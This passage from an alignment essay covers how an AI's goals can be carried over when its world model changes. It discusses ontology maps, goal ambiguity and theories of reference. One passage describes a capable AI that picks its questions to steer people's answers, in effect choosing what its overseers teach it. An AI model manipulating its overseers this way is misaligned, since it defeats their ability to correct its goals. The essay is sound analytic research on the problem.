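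De Blanc sets three requirements for the map. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic (the same structure under different names), the map should match each state to its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, the map should come close to doing this. No agent needs to move to a model that differs from its own only in names, so the second requirement matters mainly as a special case of the third. The third matters because both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to resemble it and therefore each other. That expectation is reasonable when the new model refines the old one, but much weaker for a move from classical to quantum physics.

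None of the three requirements involves the utility function. This protects the translation from anyone who wants to steer it towards a convenient goal, but it also means that a distinction on which the whole goal depends gets no more weight than any other distinction equally useful for prediction.

### Letting each model simulate the other

To find such a map, de Blanc needs to measure how close a map is to an isomorphism. An isomorphism can be reversed, so he adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and searches for both maps together. He writes the second map as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

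De Blanc's measure is based on bisimulation, an idea from computer science. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) describes the probabilistic form as a behavioural equivalence between states, in which equivalent states produce the same sequences of events and have the same value. To apply the relation to two separate models, one pools their states into a single set. De Blanc uses an approximate version, choosing the maps between the models so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as well as possible.

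To predict an action's effect in the new model using the old one, the agent translates its new state into old terms with φ, applies the action's old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. For each action x, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to the new model's matrix T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Sensor readings don't need to be translated back because both models use the same readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

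"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a probability distribution Q approximates a true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)), summed over the outcomes i.

It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q gives less probability to the things that happen under P. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it a half, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If Q gives it a tenth, the divergence is 2.30, and if Q rules it out, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc treats each column of a model's own matrices as the true distribution and the matching column of the translated matrix as the approximation, and adds up the columns. The two maps should make this total as small as possible:

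Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The two output terms follow his description in words, because his printed formula has an extra factor in each term that would make the matrix sizes incompatible.

A simple hill-climbing program searches for the maps. It starts from random ones, makes small changes and keeps those that lower the total. Such a program can get stuck at a pair of maps that no small change improves, even though a better pair exists elsewhere, and de Blanc's program found several such pairs.

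### A corridor with one more position

In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four positions are worth 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five positions. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. One might argue for the position just before it, since the corridor is longer than expected, though that would be a stretch, and any other answer seems wrong to him.

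The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New position | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Translated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mapping matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the new, longer corridor.

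Even this map predicts some moves poorly. An agent that steps right from the new middle position always arrives at new position 4. In the old model, φ places the agent at old position 2 or 3 with probability 0.5 each, and the step right takes it to old 3 or old 4. The second map sends old 4 to the right end, and it sends old 3 to new position 4 with probability 0.715 and back to the middle with probability 0.283. The correct position therefore gets a probability of only 0.36, a divergence of about 1.0, while the right end gets 0.50. Because the old model has only four positions and the new one has five, no map would remove errors of this kind entirely.

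De Blanc says that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This holds better for the old states than for the new ones. The two middle positions in the old ontology return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. In the new one, positions 2 and 4 return to themselves with probability 0.715, and the middle position with probability 0.276, which is less than its chance of landing on either neighbour.

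The goal in this example is also easy to translate, because the right end has its own sensor reading. Suppose the goal had been to stand at old position 3. The same map would make new position 4 worth 1 and new position 3, the middle, worth 0.5. Old position 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, position 4 is one step from the right end and position 3 is two steps from the left end. If the programmers wanted the agent two steps from the left end, the translated goal sends it to the wrong place.

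### Larger models, new sensors

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and invites others to find better ones. The method is hard to use with large models because its maps grow so large. The corridor needs two maps with 20 entries each, but an old model with a thousand states and a new one with a million would need two maps with a billion entries each. A model with just twenty yes-or-no variables can have a million states. De Blanc leaves open how to handle continuous models, models whose time steps differ in length, and agents that receive new sensors or motors.

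The last of these matters most for a successor. Only shared readings and shared actions connect the two models directly, and the search infers every other correspondence from them. Without common readings, the output terms have nothing to compare.

Research on transferring skills between robots has since relaxed some of these limits. Neural networks can learn to map both the states and the actions of one robot to those of another with a different body. *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency* (2024) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues called dynamics cycle-consistency, which is closely related to de Blanc's transition terms. Training penalises the maps whenever the translated next state differs from the next state that a model of the other robot predicts. Errors in that model and in the maps add up over longer sequences of steps.

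Maps based on dynamics alone are also not guaranteed to be correct. In *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that aligning one-step transitions carries no performance guarantee and may fail to identify the correspondence, and they construct a toy case in which cycle-consistency fails. Their method translates the old system's estimates of long-run reward through the maps and checks them against the rewards the new robot receives. It then mixes the translated estimates with newly learned ones, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. With this correction, they can prove a bound on performance even when the old system is a poor guide. But the correction requires rewards in the new domain, and an agent translating its goal has none, because it is still trying to work out the value of the new states.

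### The staircase

A translated goal can be well defined and still be the wrong goal. Suppose a robot lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to reach the high end, valuing each position at its number. It then learns to see more finely and distinguishes 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map from new positions to old ones drops the last digit, so positions 0 to 9 are worth 0, positions 10 to 19 are worth 1, and so on up to 9 for positions 90 to 99. The robot now gains nothing by moving within a block of ten, such as from 90 to 99. Dividing the new position by ten would make the value rise with every step toward the high end, which seems much closer to what the robot wanted.

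One reply is that the map is stochastic, so the translated goal need not jump. If φ assigned position 19 half to old position 1 and half to old position 2, position 19 would have the value 1.5. The corridor example partly supports this reply. If the four old positions have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the map in the table gives the new positions the values 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, whereas even spacing would give 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. The map smooths the goal only where splitting a new position between old ones helps prediction, because de Blanc's measure does not favour smooth goals. The line of 100 positions also raises one of his open problems, because the two models' time steps do not match. If each action moves the robot one position in either model, crossing the old line takes nine moves and crossing the new one takes 99.

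The critic who described the staircase suggested using the map to constrain the new goal instead of to produce it. The designer first chooses a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible utility function over the new states. The new goal is then the most probable function that agrees with the old goal on average, meaning that the new states that map to each old state have a mean value equal to that old state's value. The staircase meets this condition. Dividing by ten gives means of 0.45, 1.45, 2.45 and so on, so it also meets the condition after 0.45 is subtracted from every value, which changes no choices. The choice between the two functions therefore depends on the prior.

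The prior could give more probability to smooth functions, to functions that respect the symmetries of the robot's world, and to functions that a short, fast program can compute. A smooth function here gives similar values to two states if an action easily leads from one to the other. The critic calls these considerations "meta-preferences" but admits that naming them doesn't explain how to construct them. Suppose a robot is averse to risk about one resource, so it prefers a sure amount to an even chance of twice as much. If it discovers a second resource, its old goal doesn't determine whether it should be cautious about that one too. The prior has to determine this, so the designer must have considered the question in advance.

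The same critic also doubted that anyone needs to construct φ, because the evidence for a new ontology usually includes the map. For example, special relativity replaced the old range of possible velocities and came with rules for combining velocities within the new range. As with bridge laws, this helps an agent that revises its own model but not a successor trained from scratch.

### When the old plans still work

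If a successor plans in its finer model to maximise the translated goal, its plan is by definition the best one for that goal. It is less obvious whether the predecessor's plan, made with the old categories, would have been just as good. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied almost the same question by starting with a detailed model, grouping its states so that planning takes less computation, and asking how much worse the resulting plans are.

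*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function from detailed states to coarse ones, which is a deterministic ontology map. A "soft" version, due to Singh and colleagues, allows randomness. The rewards and transitions for each coarse state are weighted averages over the group of detailed states mapped to it. The weights can be any nonnegative numbers that add up to 1 within each group. An agent can use a policy for the coarse model in the detailed one by looking up the group of its current state and taking the action the policy gives for that group.

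Abel restates a theorem by Li and colleagues that gives three conditions, each sufficient for this policy to lose no value. All three concern any two states in the same group. The first is that each action earns the same reward in both states and has the same probability of leading into each group. This is bisimulation again, now required to hold exactly. The second is that each action has the same long-run value in both states under the best policy. The third is that both states have the same best action, with the same long-run value.

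Merging states that share a best action can still lead an agent to choose badly in other states. For example, waiting might be the best action in two rooms but earn 10 in one and 0 in the other. From a hallway, the agent can take a door to the room worth 0 or a side exit worth 3. If the coarse model merges the rooms with equal weights, it values the merged room at 5, so the agent takes the door and gets nothing.

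When a goal is translated with a non-random map, new states that map to the same old state get the same value. This automatically meets half of the bisimulation condition. The other half requires their transitions to match, and in the corridor they don't. If new positions 2 and 3 both map to old position 2, a step right from position 2 stays in that group, while a step right from position 3 leaves it. Meeting both halves guarantees that an old plan remains optimal, but a plan can remain optimal without meeting both, as walking right does in the longer corridor.

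A goal can translate clearly into new concepts even when the old plan for achieving it fails. Suppose a waterworks' old system classifies water only as safe or unsafe, and its new one measures lead and bacteria separately. Boiling kills the bacteria but leaves the lead, and a lead filter removes the lead but leaves the bacteria. The old system classifies water with either contaminant as unsafe, so it has to choose a single treatment for both. The new system can pursue the same goal of safe water better because it can choose a treatment for each contaminant.

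A theorem in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows how much reward an agent can lose when it can't tell two states apart. In its example, there are four states and two actions, and the agent treats two of the states as one. Both give a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, so comparing only their rewards would reveal no problem with merging them. But their best actions differ, and the agent chooses correctly only half the time. Each mistake loses it some chance of reaching a state that gives a reward from then on. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however long the agent learns, while for a learner that distinguishes all four states it grows only roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

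Exact matches are rare, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies groups of states that are merely similar. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the long-run values of each action differ by at most ε within a group, the best coarse policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in the detailed model, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, and the highest possible return is 10. If instead the rewards and transition probabilities are within ε, the bound also grows with the number of detailed states. With 100 detailed states and the same γ and ε, it is about 1,800, which is uninformative because it far exceeds the highest possible return. The first bound is much more useful, but applying it requires the long-run values, and computing those amounts to solving the detailed problem.

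A distance between states of two different models would measure the mismatch directly. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define one for models that share their actions. For each action, they add the difference in reward to γ times the smallest average distance between next states, over all ways of matching one model's next-state probabilities to the other's. The distance between the original two states is the largest such sum over all actions. The definition is recursive, but applying it repeatedly from zero leads to a unique answer. Tao and colleagues prove that two states' best achievable returns never differ by more than the distance between the states. If a system carries an old policy over to a new model through a map from new states to old ones, the policy's loss in the new model is at most a weighted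 sum of its loss in the old model and the distance between matched states.

They also prove that the distance from a first model to a third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third. So across a line of successors, the mismatch between the first and last models is at most the sum of the mismatches at each replacement. However, calculating the distance requires a reward function for both models. If the new model's rewards come from the translated goal, a small distance is evidence that the old plans still serve that goal, but it doesn't show whether the successor actually has the goal.

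### Two successors at the waterworks

To compare a successor's goal with the old one, someone has to choose the vocabulary in which to compare them. Suppose the waterworks' old goal values safe water at 1 and unsafe water at 0, and two candidate successors, A and B, track lead and bacteria. Their utility functions are known:

| State | Old category | Translated goal | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
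| Lead and bacteria both low | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only lead high | Unsafe | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Only bacteria high | Unsafe | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both high | Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way to compare them is to average each successor's values within each old category, as the theory of state abstraction does with rewards. With equal weights, the three unsafe states average 0.27 for A and 0.30 for B, so in the old vocabulary A's goal is (1, 0.27) and B's is (1, 0.30). Both equal the old goal (1, 0) up to a positive scale and a constant, so by this test each successor has the same goal as its predecessor. But the test rules out very little, because with only two categories, every goal that prefers safe water on average passes.

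The other way is to translate the old goal into the new vocabulary and compare all four values. The Pearson distance suits this because it ignores scale and added constants. A's values have a correlation of 0.89 with the translated goal, so the distance is √((1 − 0.89)/2), or about 0.24. B's values have a correlation of 0.64 and a distance of about 0.43. Neither successor matches the old goal any more, and B is further from it than A.

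The difference shows up in their choices. Suppose each of them can choose between water that is certain to be high in lead only and a source with an 85% chance of being clean and a 15% chance of containing both contaminants. The translated goal favours the second option, with an expected value of 0.85 against 0. A also prefers the second, by 0.85 to 0.4, but B prefers the first, by 0.9 to 0.85.

These distances treat the four states as equally important, and other weights can reverse the order. Suppose half of all water samples are clean, 2% are high only in lead, 24% are high only in bacteria, and 24% are high in both. If we weight each state by how often it occurs, A's distance from the translated goal is 0.17 and B's is 0.13. B now looks like the more faithful successor because its one serious departure is in the lead-only state, which is rare in these samples but would be common in a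 town with old lead pipes.

Equal weights are not a neutral choice either. If the successor's ontology splits "only lead high" into lead from pipes and lead from solder, and B values each at 0.9, there are five equally weighted states instead of four. B's distance then rises from 0.43 to 0.51, although its preferences have not changed.

The weights also matter when averaging values back into the old categories, if the old goal has at least three categories. Suppose a closed tap is worth 0.5 to the old system and to both successors. With equal weights, B values unsafe water at 0.30 on average and prefers to close the tap, as the old system does. If 60% of the unsafe water were high in lead only, the average would be 0.54, and B would prefer to keep the tap open.

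It is also unclear whether A's distance of 0.24 counts against it. The translated goal treats water with one contaminant as no better than water with both, but only because the old system could not tell them apart. People at the waterworks might well prefer A's values to the translated ones, and neither the old goal nor the map can settle the matter.

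## What if several translations fit equally well?

The waterworks' old system treated all contaminated water as equally unsafe, so its goal did not determine which of two successors, with different attitudes to lead, was faithful to it. A goal can become ambiguous like this for two reasons. A successor may draw finer distinctions that split one of the goal's categories, or the old and new ontologies may line up in several ways that fit the evidence equally well, so that the translated goal depends on which ontology map someone happens to choose.

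### Is carbon-14 carbon?

The diamond maximizer counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose it learns about neutrons and finds that nearly 99% of atoms with six protons have six neutrons, about 1% have seven, and a tiny fraction have eight. Those with eight, called carbon-14, form the same bonds as other carbon atoms, so they can make up a diamond. But they are about 17% heavier than those with six neutrons, and they are radioactive, so half of them turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The agent now has to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts.

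The diamonds that the programmers showed the agent do not settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Every natural diamond contains some carbon-13, so an agent that learned from samples already treats carbon-13 as carbon. But natural diamonds contain almost no carbon-14, because they are far older than its half-life. More physics does not help either, since the agent may know everything about the nucleus and still not know what to count. The word "amount" also becomes ambiguous. A kilogram of carbon-14 diamond contains 14% fewer atoms than a kilogram of carbon-12 diamond, so an agent that counts atoms and one that weighs diamonds now disagree about how much diamond there is, though they agreed on natural diamonds.

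Chemists once faced nearly the same question. They had assumed that each element had its own atomic weight and chemical behaviour. *Elements and Atoms* recounts how Frederick Soddy then concluded that several substances with different atomic weights were chemically the same element, and named them isotopes. According to Nye (2015), Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy argued in 1914 that isotopes were chemically identical because one could replace another in crystals and in electrochemical reactions. Kasimir Fajans thought they were only very similar, and drew on thermodynamic arguments from an unpublished paper by Michael Polanyi.

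Paneth also considered what would follow if chemists defined elements by atomic weight. Mixing lead of atomic weight 207.2 with lead of atomic weight 206.0 could produce a substance of weight 206.6, which would count as a new element. Anyone could make as many elements as they liked by changing the proportions. Chemists instead defined elements by their number of protons, which kept the periodic table simple. Simplicity was a good reason for chemists to choose that definition, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants a diamond to last a million years.

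Yudkowsky compares carbon-14 to a chimpanzee. People are used to valuing whole human minds. When they describe minds by their parts, they find that a chimpanzee has many of the same brain areas and can reason from ends to means, but has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to care about a chimpanzee as they care about a person. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain areas and abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if its author wasn't thinking of them. A definition that requires recursive language also excludes newborn babies.

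So deciding what belongs in an old category is a value judgment, even when it looks like a technical step. De Blanc's procedure makes this judgment implicitly. It would probably match carbon-14 to "carbon", because the two behave alike in most reactions, but if the model had to predict Geiger counter readings, the best match might be another radioactive element.

### Keeping several candidates

Stuart Armstrong proposes noticing when a goal has become ambiguous and keeping several versions of it. In *Generalised models*, he uses the term "model splintering" for a change of world model after which the features that a goal relied on no longer apply or no longer occur together. He calls extending a concept across such a change "concept extrapolation".

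He describes a model by its features, the situations it covers and the probabilities with which some features predict others. A new model refines an old one if it predicts at least as well and there is a map q that takes some of the new situations to the old ones and reaches every old one. Let R be the old reward function. A refactoring of R is any reward function R\* on the new features for which

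R\*(e) = R(q(e)), for every new situation e that q covers.

This is de Blanc's translated goal, except that q may leave out some new situations, while his map gives every new state a value. R\* can take any value in the situations q leaves out.

Suppose a sorting robot earns a reward for each red object, and in its factory the red objects are all smooth cubes while the blue ones are all furry eggs. Its new model also tracks shape and texture. Counting red objects, counting cubes and counting smooth objects are all refactorings of the old reward. Any weighted sum of these counts is also a refactoring if the weights add up to 1, such as two points per cube minus one point per red object. In the factory, all of these give the same totals. If a blue cube arrives, it earns 0 points for counting red objects, 1 for counting cubes and 2 for the weighted sum.

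Armstrong says that a reward splinters when two "natural" refactorings, those that are simple to state in the new features, clearly disagree. He considers only natural refactorings because some refactorings will always disagree, such as one that counts every red object except the one that arrives next Tuesday. He leaves open how to measure simplicity, and a rule's simplicity depends on the list of features. Different rules are simple in a model that records temperature than in one that records the difference from normal temperature.

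He also describes a problem for systems that change their models more than once. Suppose the robot's first new model tracks only colour in the wider world, and a later one adds shape. The reward becomes "count red objects" in the first model and stays that way in the second. Had the first model tracked both features, there would have been two natural rewards, one for red things and one for cubes. The training data were ambiguous all along, but translating the reward through the colour-only model hid this. Developers of successive systems would therefore do well to check each one against the original cases as well as against its immediate predecessor.

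The number of candidates worth keeping depends on which features vary separately in practice. Armstrong's example on AXRP is a classifier that learns from pictures of a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", and a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the classifier could also sort the pictures by any curve of either digit, so the data allow hundreds of rules. If the system later sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. Other candidates would be useful if it saw pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit differ.

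Having found several candidates, the system has to act. The essay *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that earns a reward whenever a person clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". It notices that people who click also smile. Later it meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random, so it can no longer tell whether the reward was for clicks, for smiles or for some mixture. The essay's measure of how much this matters compares two quantities. Let V(R) be the highest expected value that any plan achieves under reward R, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights that the system gives to its candidates. The measure is

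Σ wᵢV(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢRᵢ).

The first term is the average result if each candidate could have its own best plan, and the second is the best result when one plan has to serve the weighted mixture. The difference is zero if one plan is best for every candidate, and otherwise positive. Suppose the diamond maximizer can make 200 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond or 80 tonnes of ordinary diamond:

| Plan | Any carbon counts | Only stable carbon counts | Equal mixture |
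|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 tonnes of ordinary diamond | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The best plans for the two candidates score 200 and 80, which average 140. The best plan for the mixture scores 100, so the measure is 140 − 100 = 40. If the first plan produced only 70 tonnes, ordinary diamond would be the best choice under both candidates and the measure would be 0. The goal would still be just as ambiguous, but the ambiguity would not affect what the agent did.

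When the measure is high, the essay recommends caution, for instance judging each plan mainly by the candidate that gives it the lowest score. That rule chooses the 80 tonnes of ordinary diamond, whereas the equal mixture chooses carbon-14. But the rule's choice depends on which candidates are on the list. If every diamond the programmers showed the agent was mined, then "only diamonds formed underground count" is also a candidate. With that candidate included, both plans have a worst-case score of 0, so the rule can't choose between them. The choice can also depend on scale, because doubling all of one candidate's values doesn't change its preferences but can change which candidate gives a plan the lowest score.

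The agent could also ask people, choosing the questions that best separate the candidates. For carbon-14, a single question would be enough. According to the essay, this will probably stop working as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that can predict the answer to each possible question can choose the answer by choosing the question. Its designers could label some questions as manipulative and train it to avoid them. But eventually it might know how to get either answer using questions that count as honest, so people could teach it only what it had in effect already chosen. It would then have to rely on its own judgement, and the essay suggests adding another layer of caution.

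The robot can be cautious or ask questions only if it notices the ambiguity, and the candidate translations can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the factory keeps one red cube in a display case for visitors. Under every natural translation of "sort the red cubes", the robot should take that cube out and sort it, so it has no reason to pause.

Armstrong said on AXRP that no theory shows that extrapolation has to work or has to fail, and that his formalism is general enough to produce toy examples of both. He regards this as mainly an experimental question. A concept can have one successor, as mass did when physicists adopted relativity, or several. The old concept of temperature led both to a physical quantity, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

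### Simpler values

Some values may have no good translation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes a person who disapproves of betting and then learns a theory of decisions in which every action with an uncertain result is a bet. "Betting" is not a basic category in the new theory, so it is hard to go on disapproving of it. Ngo suspects that few human values would fit into a much more sophisticated ontology. He thinks they began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as stand-ins for reproductive success. Such rules tend to be messy, and people find it hard to keep caring about them after understanding them.

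The betting example is weaker than it looks. The theory turns the sharp distinction between buying groceries and betting a month's wages on a horse into a matter of degree, but someone can still dislike large, needless risks. Likewise, people did not stop valuing one another when they learned that they were made of atoms. Happiness may not appear in a complete physical description of a brain, but it appears in any useful description of a human life, and a person may reasonably object to an AI that insists on describing her without it. Ngo's worry is more convincing for concepts that fail even at the level of description where people use them. If someone could copy a mind into two bodies, for example, the old idea of "the same person" would not determine which copy the original person should care about.

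Ngo also describes what he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. This makes the values apply to more cases but also changes them. Suppose someone cares that a particular gear in a machine keeps turning, and this gear drives the piston. If repairs gradually replace all its atoms, "this gear" no longer has clear boundaries, but "the gear that drives the piston" does. A critic replied that the person's value has not changed, because the repairs only showed her what she had valued all along. No fact about the gear could settle which of them is right.

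Using simplicity to resolve edge cases can lead far from the original goal. "Atoms each bonded to four others of the same kind" is simpler than the definition of diamond and covers every diamond, but it also covers silicon and germanium crystals, which have the same structure. Yudkowsky's suggested search pattern for finding diamonds in a changing model excludes these crystals because it also requires each atom to be made of three kinds of smaller things, six of each. Read strictly, though, the pattern also excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14, which have more than six neutrons.

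It is unclear how strongly AI systems would tend to simplify their values. The same critic pointed out that a system's wish for simplicity would have to outweigh the values it was simplifying, and that the simplest values are no values at all. The wish seems to vary among people. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people why harmless but disgusting acts were wrong, university students readily gave general principles, while working-class adults a few blocks away often found the question baffling.

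### What the word referred to all along

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), developed a theory on which the edge cases may already have answers. They argued that people fix what "gold" or "water" refers to by pointing at samples, not by describing it. The word then refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. On his view, this liquid is not water, and it was not water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart.

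For an AI, this would mean stating the goal as "more of whatever these samples are". The carbon-14 question then has an answer if the underlying nature of carbon is its number of protons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, atomic number is enough to pick out any element. A successor that learned about neutrons would have discovered something about carbon without needing to change its goal.

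But the stone that the programmers point at is a piece of diamond, of carbon, of crystal and of solid matter, and pointing does not show which of these the word refers to. Even the meaning of "the same element" was disputed, with Fajans disagreeing with Paneth and Hevesy. Usage is inconsistent elsewhere too. Jewellers kept separate names for rubies and sapphires, which are the same mineral, corundum, with different impurities, but a topaz of any colour is called a topaz. Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that in many such cases scientists made a word's meaning more precise rather than discovering what it had always meant.

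The theory is also about what words refer to, while the agent needs to know what to value. Kripke holds that "heat" refers to the motion of molecules, and that the feeling of warmth is only how people first identified it. A hotel manager who wants the rooms to be the right temperature mostly cares about the feeling. A successor that kept the physical quantity constant while dry air and draughts made the guests shiver would be pursuing the wrong goal, even though it had the referent right. The word "person" may not refer to anything with a hidden nature, and if biologists decided that it had always referred to one species, that would not tell anyone how to treat a chimpanzee.

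### Quine's translator

The evidence may never be enough to determine which new concept corresponds to which old one. W. V. Quine raised this doubt in *Word and Object* (1960) by imagining a linguist who meets a people whose language has no known relation to any other. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at rabbits and noting whether speakers agree that the word applies.

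These tests cannot separate "rabbit" from "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. The linguist could ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but first she has to translate "the same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", then "undetached rabbit part" still fits every answer. Quine concluded that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers say or would say. He thought no further fact, even one the linguist could never discover, would make one of these manuals right and the others wrong.

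Noam Chomsky objected that this is the ordinary situation in science, where the evidence always fits more than one theory. Gareth Evans argued that the rival manuals fit less well when speakers combine words. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", then "white gavagai" should be true of a brown rabbit with a white tail, but speakers would deny that it is. The translator can avoid this problem by translating "white" as "part of a white animal", and Quine would allow this. But each such change makes the manual more complicated, which gives a linguist who prefers simple explanations a reason to reject it.

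A system's choices are also evidence of what its words mean, but an interpreter can still defend a rival translation by changing how other words are translated. Suppose a successor's goal is "more gavagai". If "gavagai" means "rabbit", two rabbits that each live for a year serve the goal better than one that lives for two. If it means "stage in a rabbit's life", the options are about equal, so the successor's choice seems to show which meaning is right. But an interpreter who prefers "stage" can translate "more" as "belonging to more animals", and then both translations predict that the successor will choose two rabbits.

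Developers can also inspect a successor's internal workings, which Quine's linguist could not do with her speakers. This gives them more evidence, but they still have to decide what an internal pattern stands for.

### Reshuffled reference

Putnam gave the doubt a precise form in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He defined two odd words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose referents depend on how things stand in the world:

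| Situation | "Cat\*" refers to | "Mat\*" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True | True |
| Some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False | False |

The two sentences are true in exactly the same situations. Putnam proved a general version of this result. If someone swaps the objects around in each possible world and adjusts what every name and predicate refers to accordingly, every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world, although almost no word refers to what it did before. So even knowing exactly which sentences are true in each possible world would not determine what the words refer to.

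This has limited importance for goals, because a utility function over whole states of the world depends on which states are actual, and the reshuffling leaves every state as it was. If a system's goal is to have more cats on mats, the reshuffled reading makes that goal about other objects, but the system still ranks all states in the same order and acts the same way.

Having several equally good translations does harm when only part of the language has a fixed meaning. For example, suppose an agent on a ring of four positions can only step clockwise, and every position looks the same to it. Its goal is to be at position 4. Its successor models the same ring but has its own names for the positions. De Blanc's measure of mismatch is zero for four maps, one for each way of turning the ring, and each map sends the goal to a different position. If one of the positions is beside an open furnace,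 the developers' choice of map determines whether the successor's goal is to be there. A sensor that gives a different reading at position 4 would leave only one map with zero mismatch.

The natural objection to Putnam is that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, so "cat" cannot refer to cherries. Putnam answered that the reshuffling applies to the word "causes" as well. Insisting on real causes only adds another sentence that needs interpreting to the theory.

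### Davidson's limit on difference

Quine and Putnam worried that there are too many translations, but a successor's developers might worry that there is none. Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that total failure of translation makes no sense. To recognise an activity as speech, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs to the speaker, and she can identify those beliefs only against a background of beliefs that they share. If she found no agreement anywhere, she would have no reason to think that the noises were a language.

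Translation can partly fail, but Davidson thought we can never clearly tell from such a failure whether two people differ in their concepts or in their beliefs. In his example, a companion sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. An interpreter usually picks whichever explanation makes the companion more reasonable overall. Developers who watch a successor system heat an empty room face the same choice, but must also consider that its goal may have changed.

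Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what people can recognise does not limit what there is to understand. People who had the minds of nine-year-olds all their lives would not be able to understand Maxwell's equations, though ordinary adults could. Other beings might likewise have concepts that ordinary adults could not understand. The argument applies directly to a successor that is more capable than its overseers.

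Even if Davidson is right, his argument guarantees less than an overseer needs. Shared beliefs about walls, doors and the time of day would be enough to recognise the heating controller as having beliefs, but it could still lack the concept of an occupied room, which the goal requires.

### Are some meanings more natural?

David Lewis replied to Putnam in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), building on his "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that only some ways of grouping things are natural, meaning that they reflect real similarities. Cats have much more in common than the members of a group made up of cats in some situations and cherries in others. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language has to fit how people use it and, as far as possible, give its words natural meanings. The reshuffled readings fit the use equally well, but the meanings they assign are less natural.

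Lewis answered the charge that his naturalness requirement is one more sentence to interpret by saying that interpretations have to meet it whether or not anyone states it. "Cat" refers to cats because cats are the more natural candidate, not because people have a theory that says so. He applied the same idea to beliefs and desires. Someone's behaviour always fits some bizarre desire combined with bizarre beliefs, and Lewis thought that the sensible attributions are correct partly because their contents are more natural. This would also rule out attributing a goal to collect every red object except next Tuesday's.

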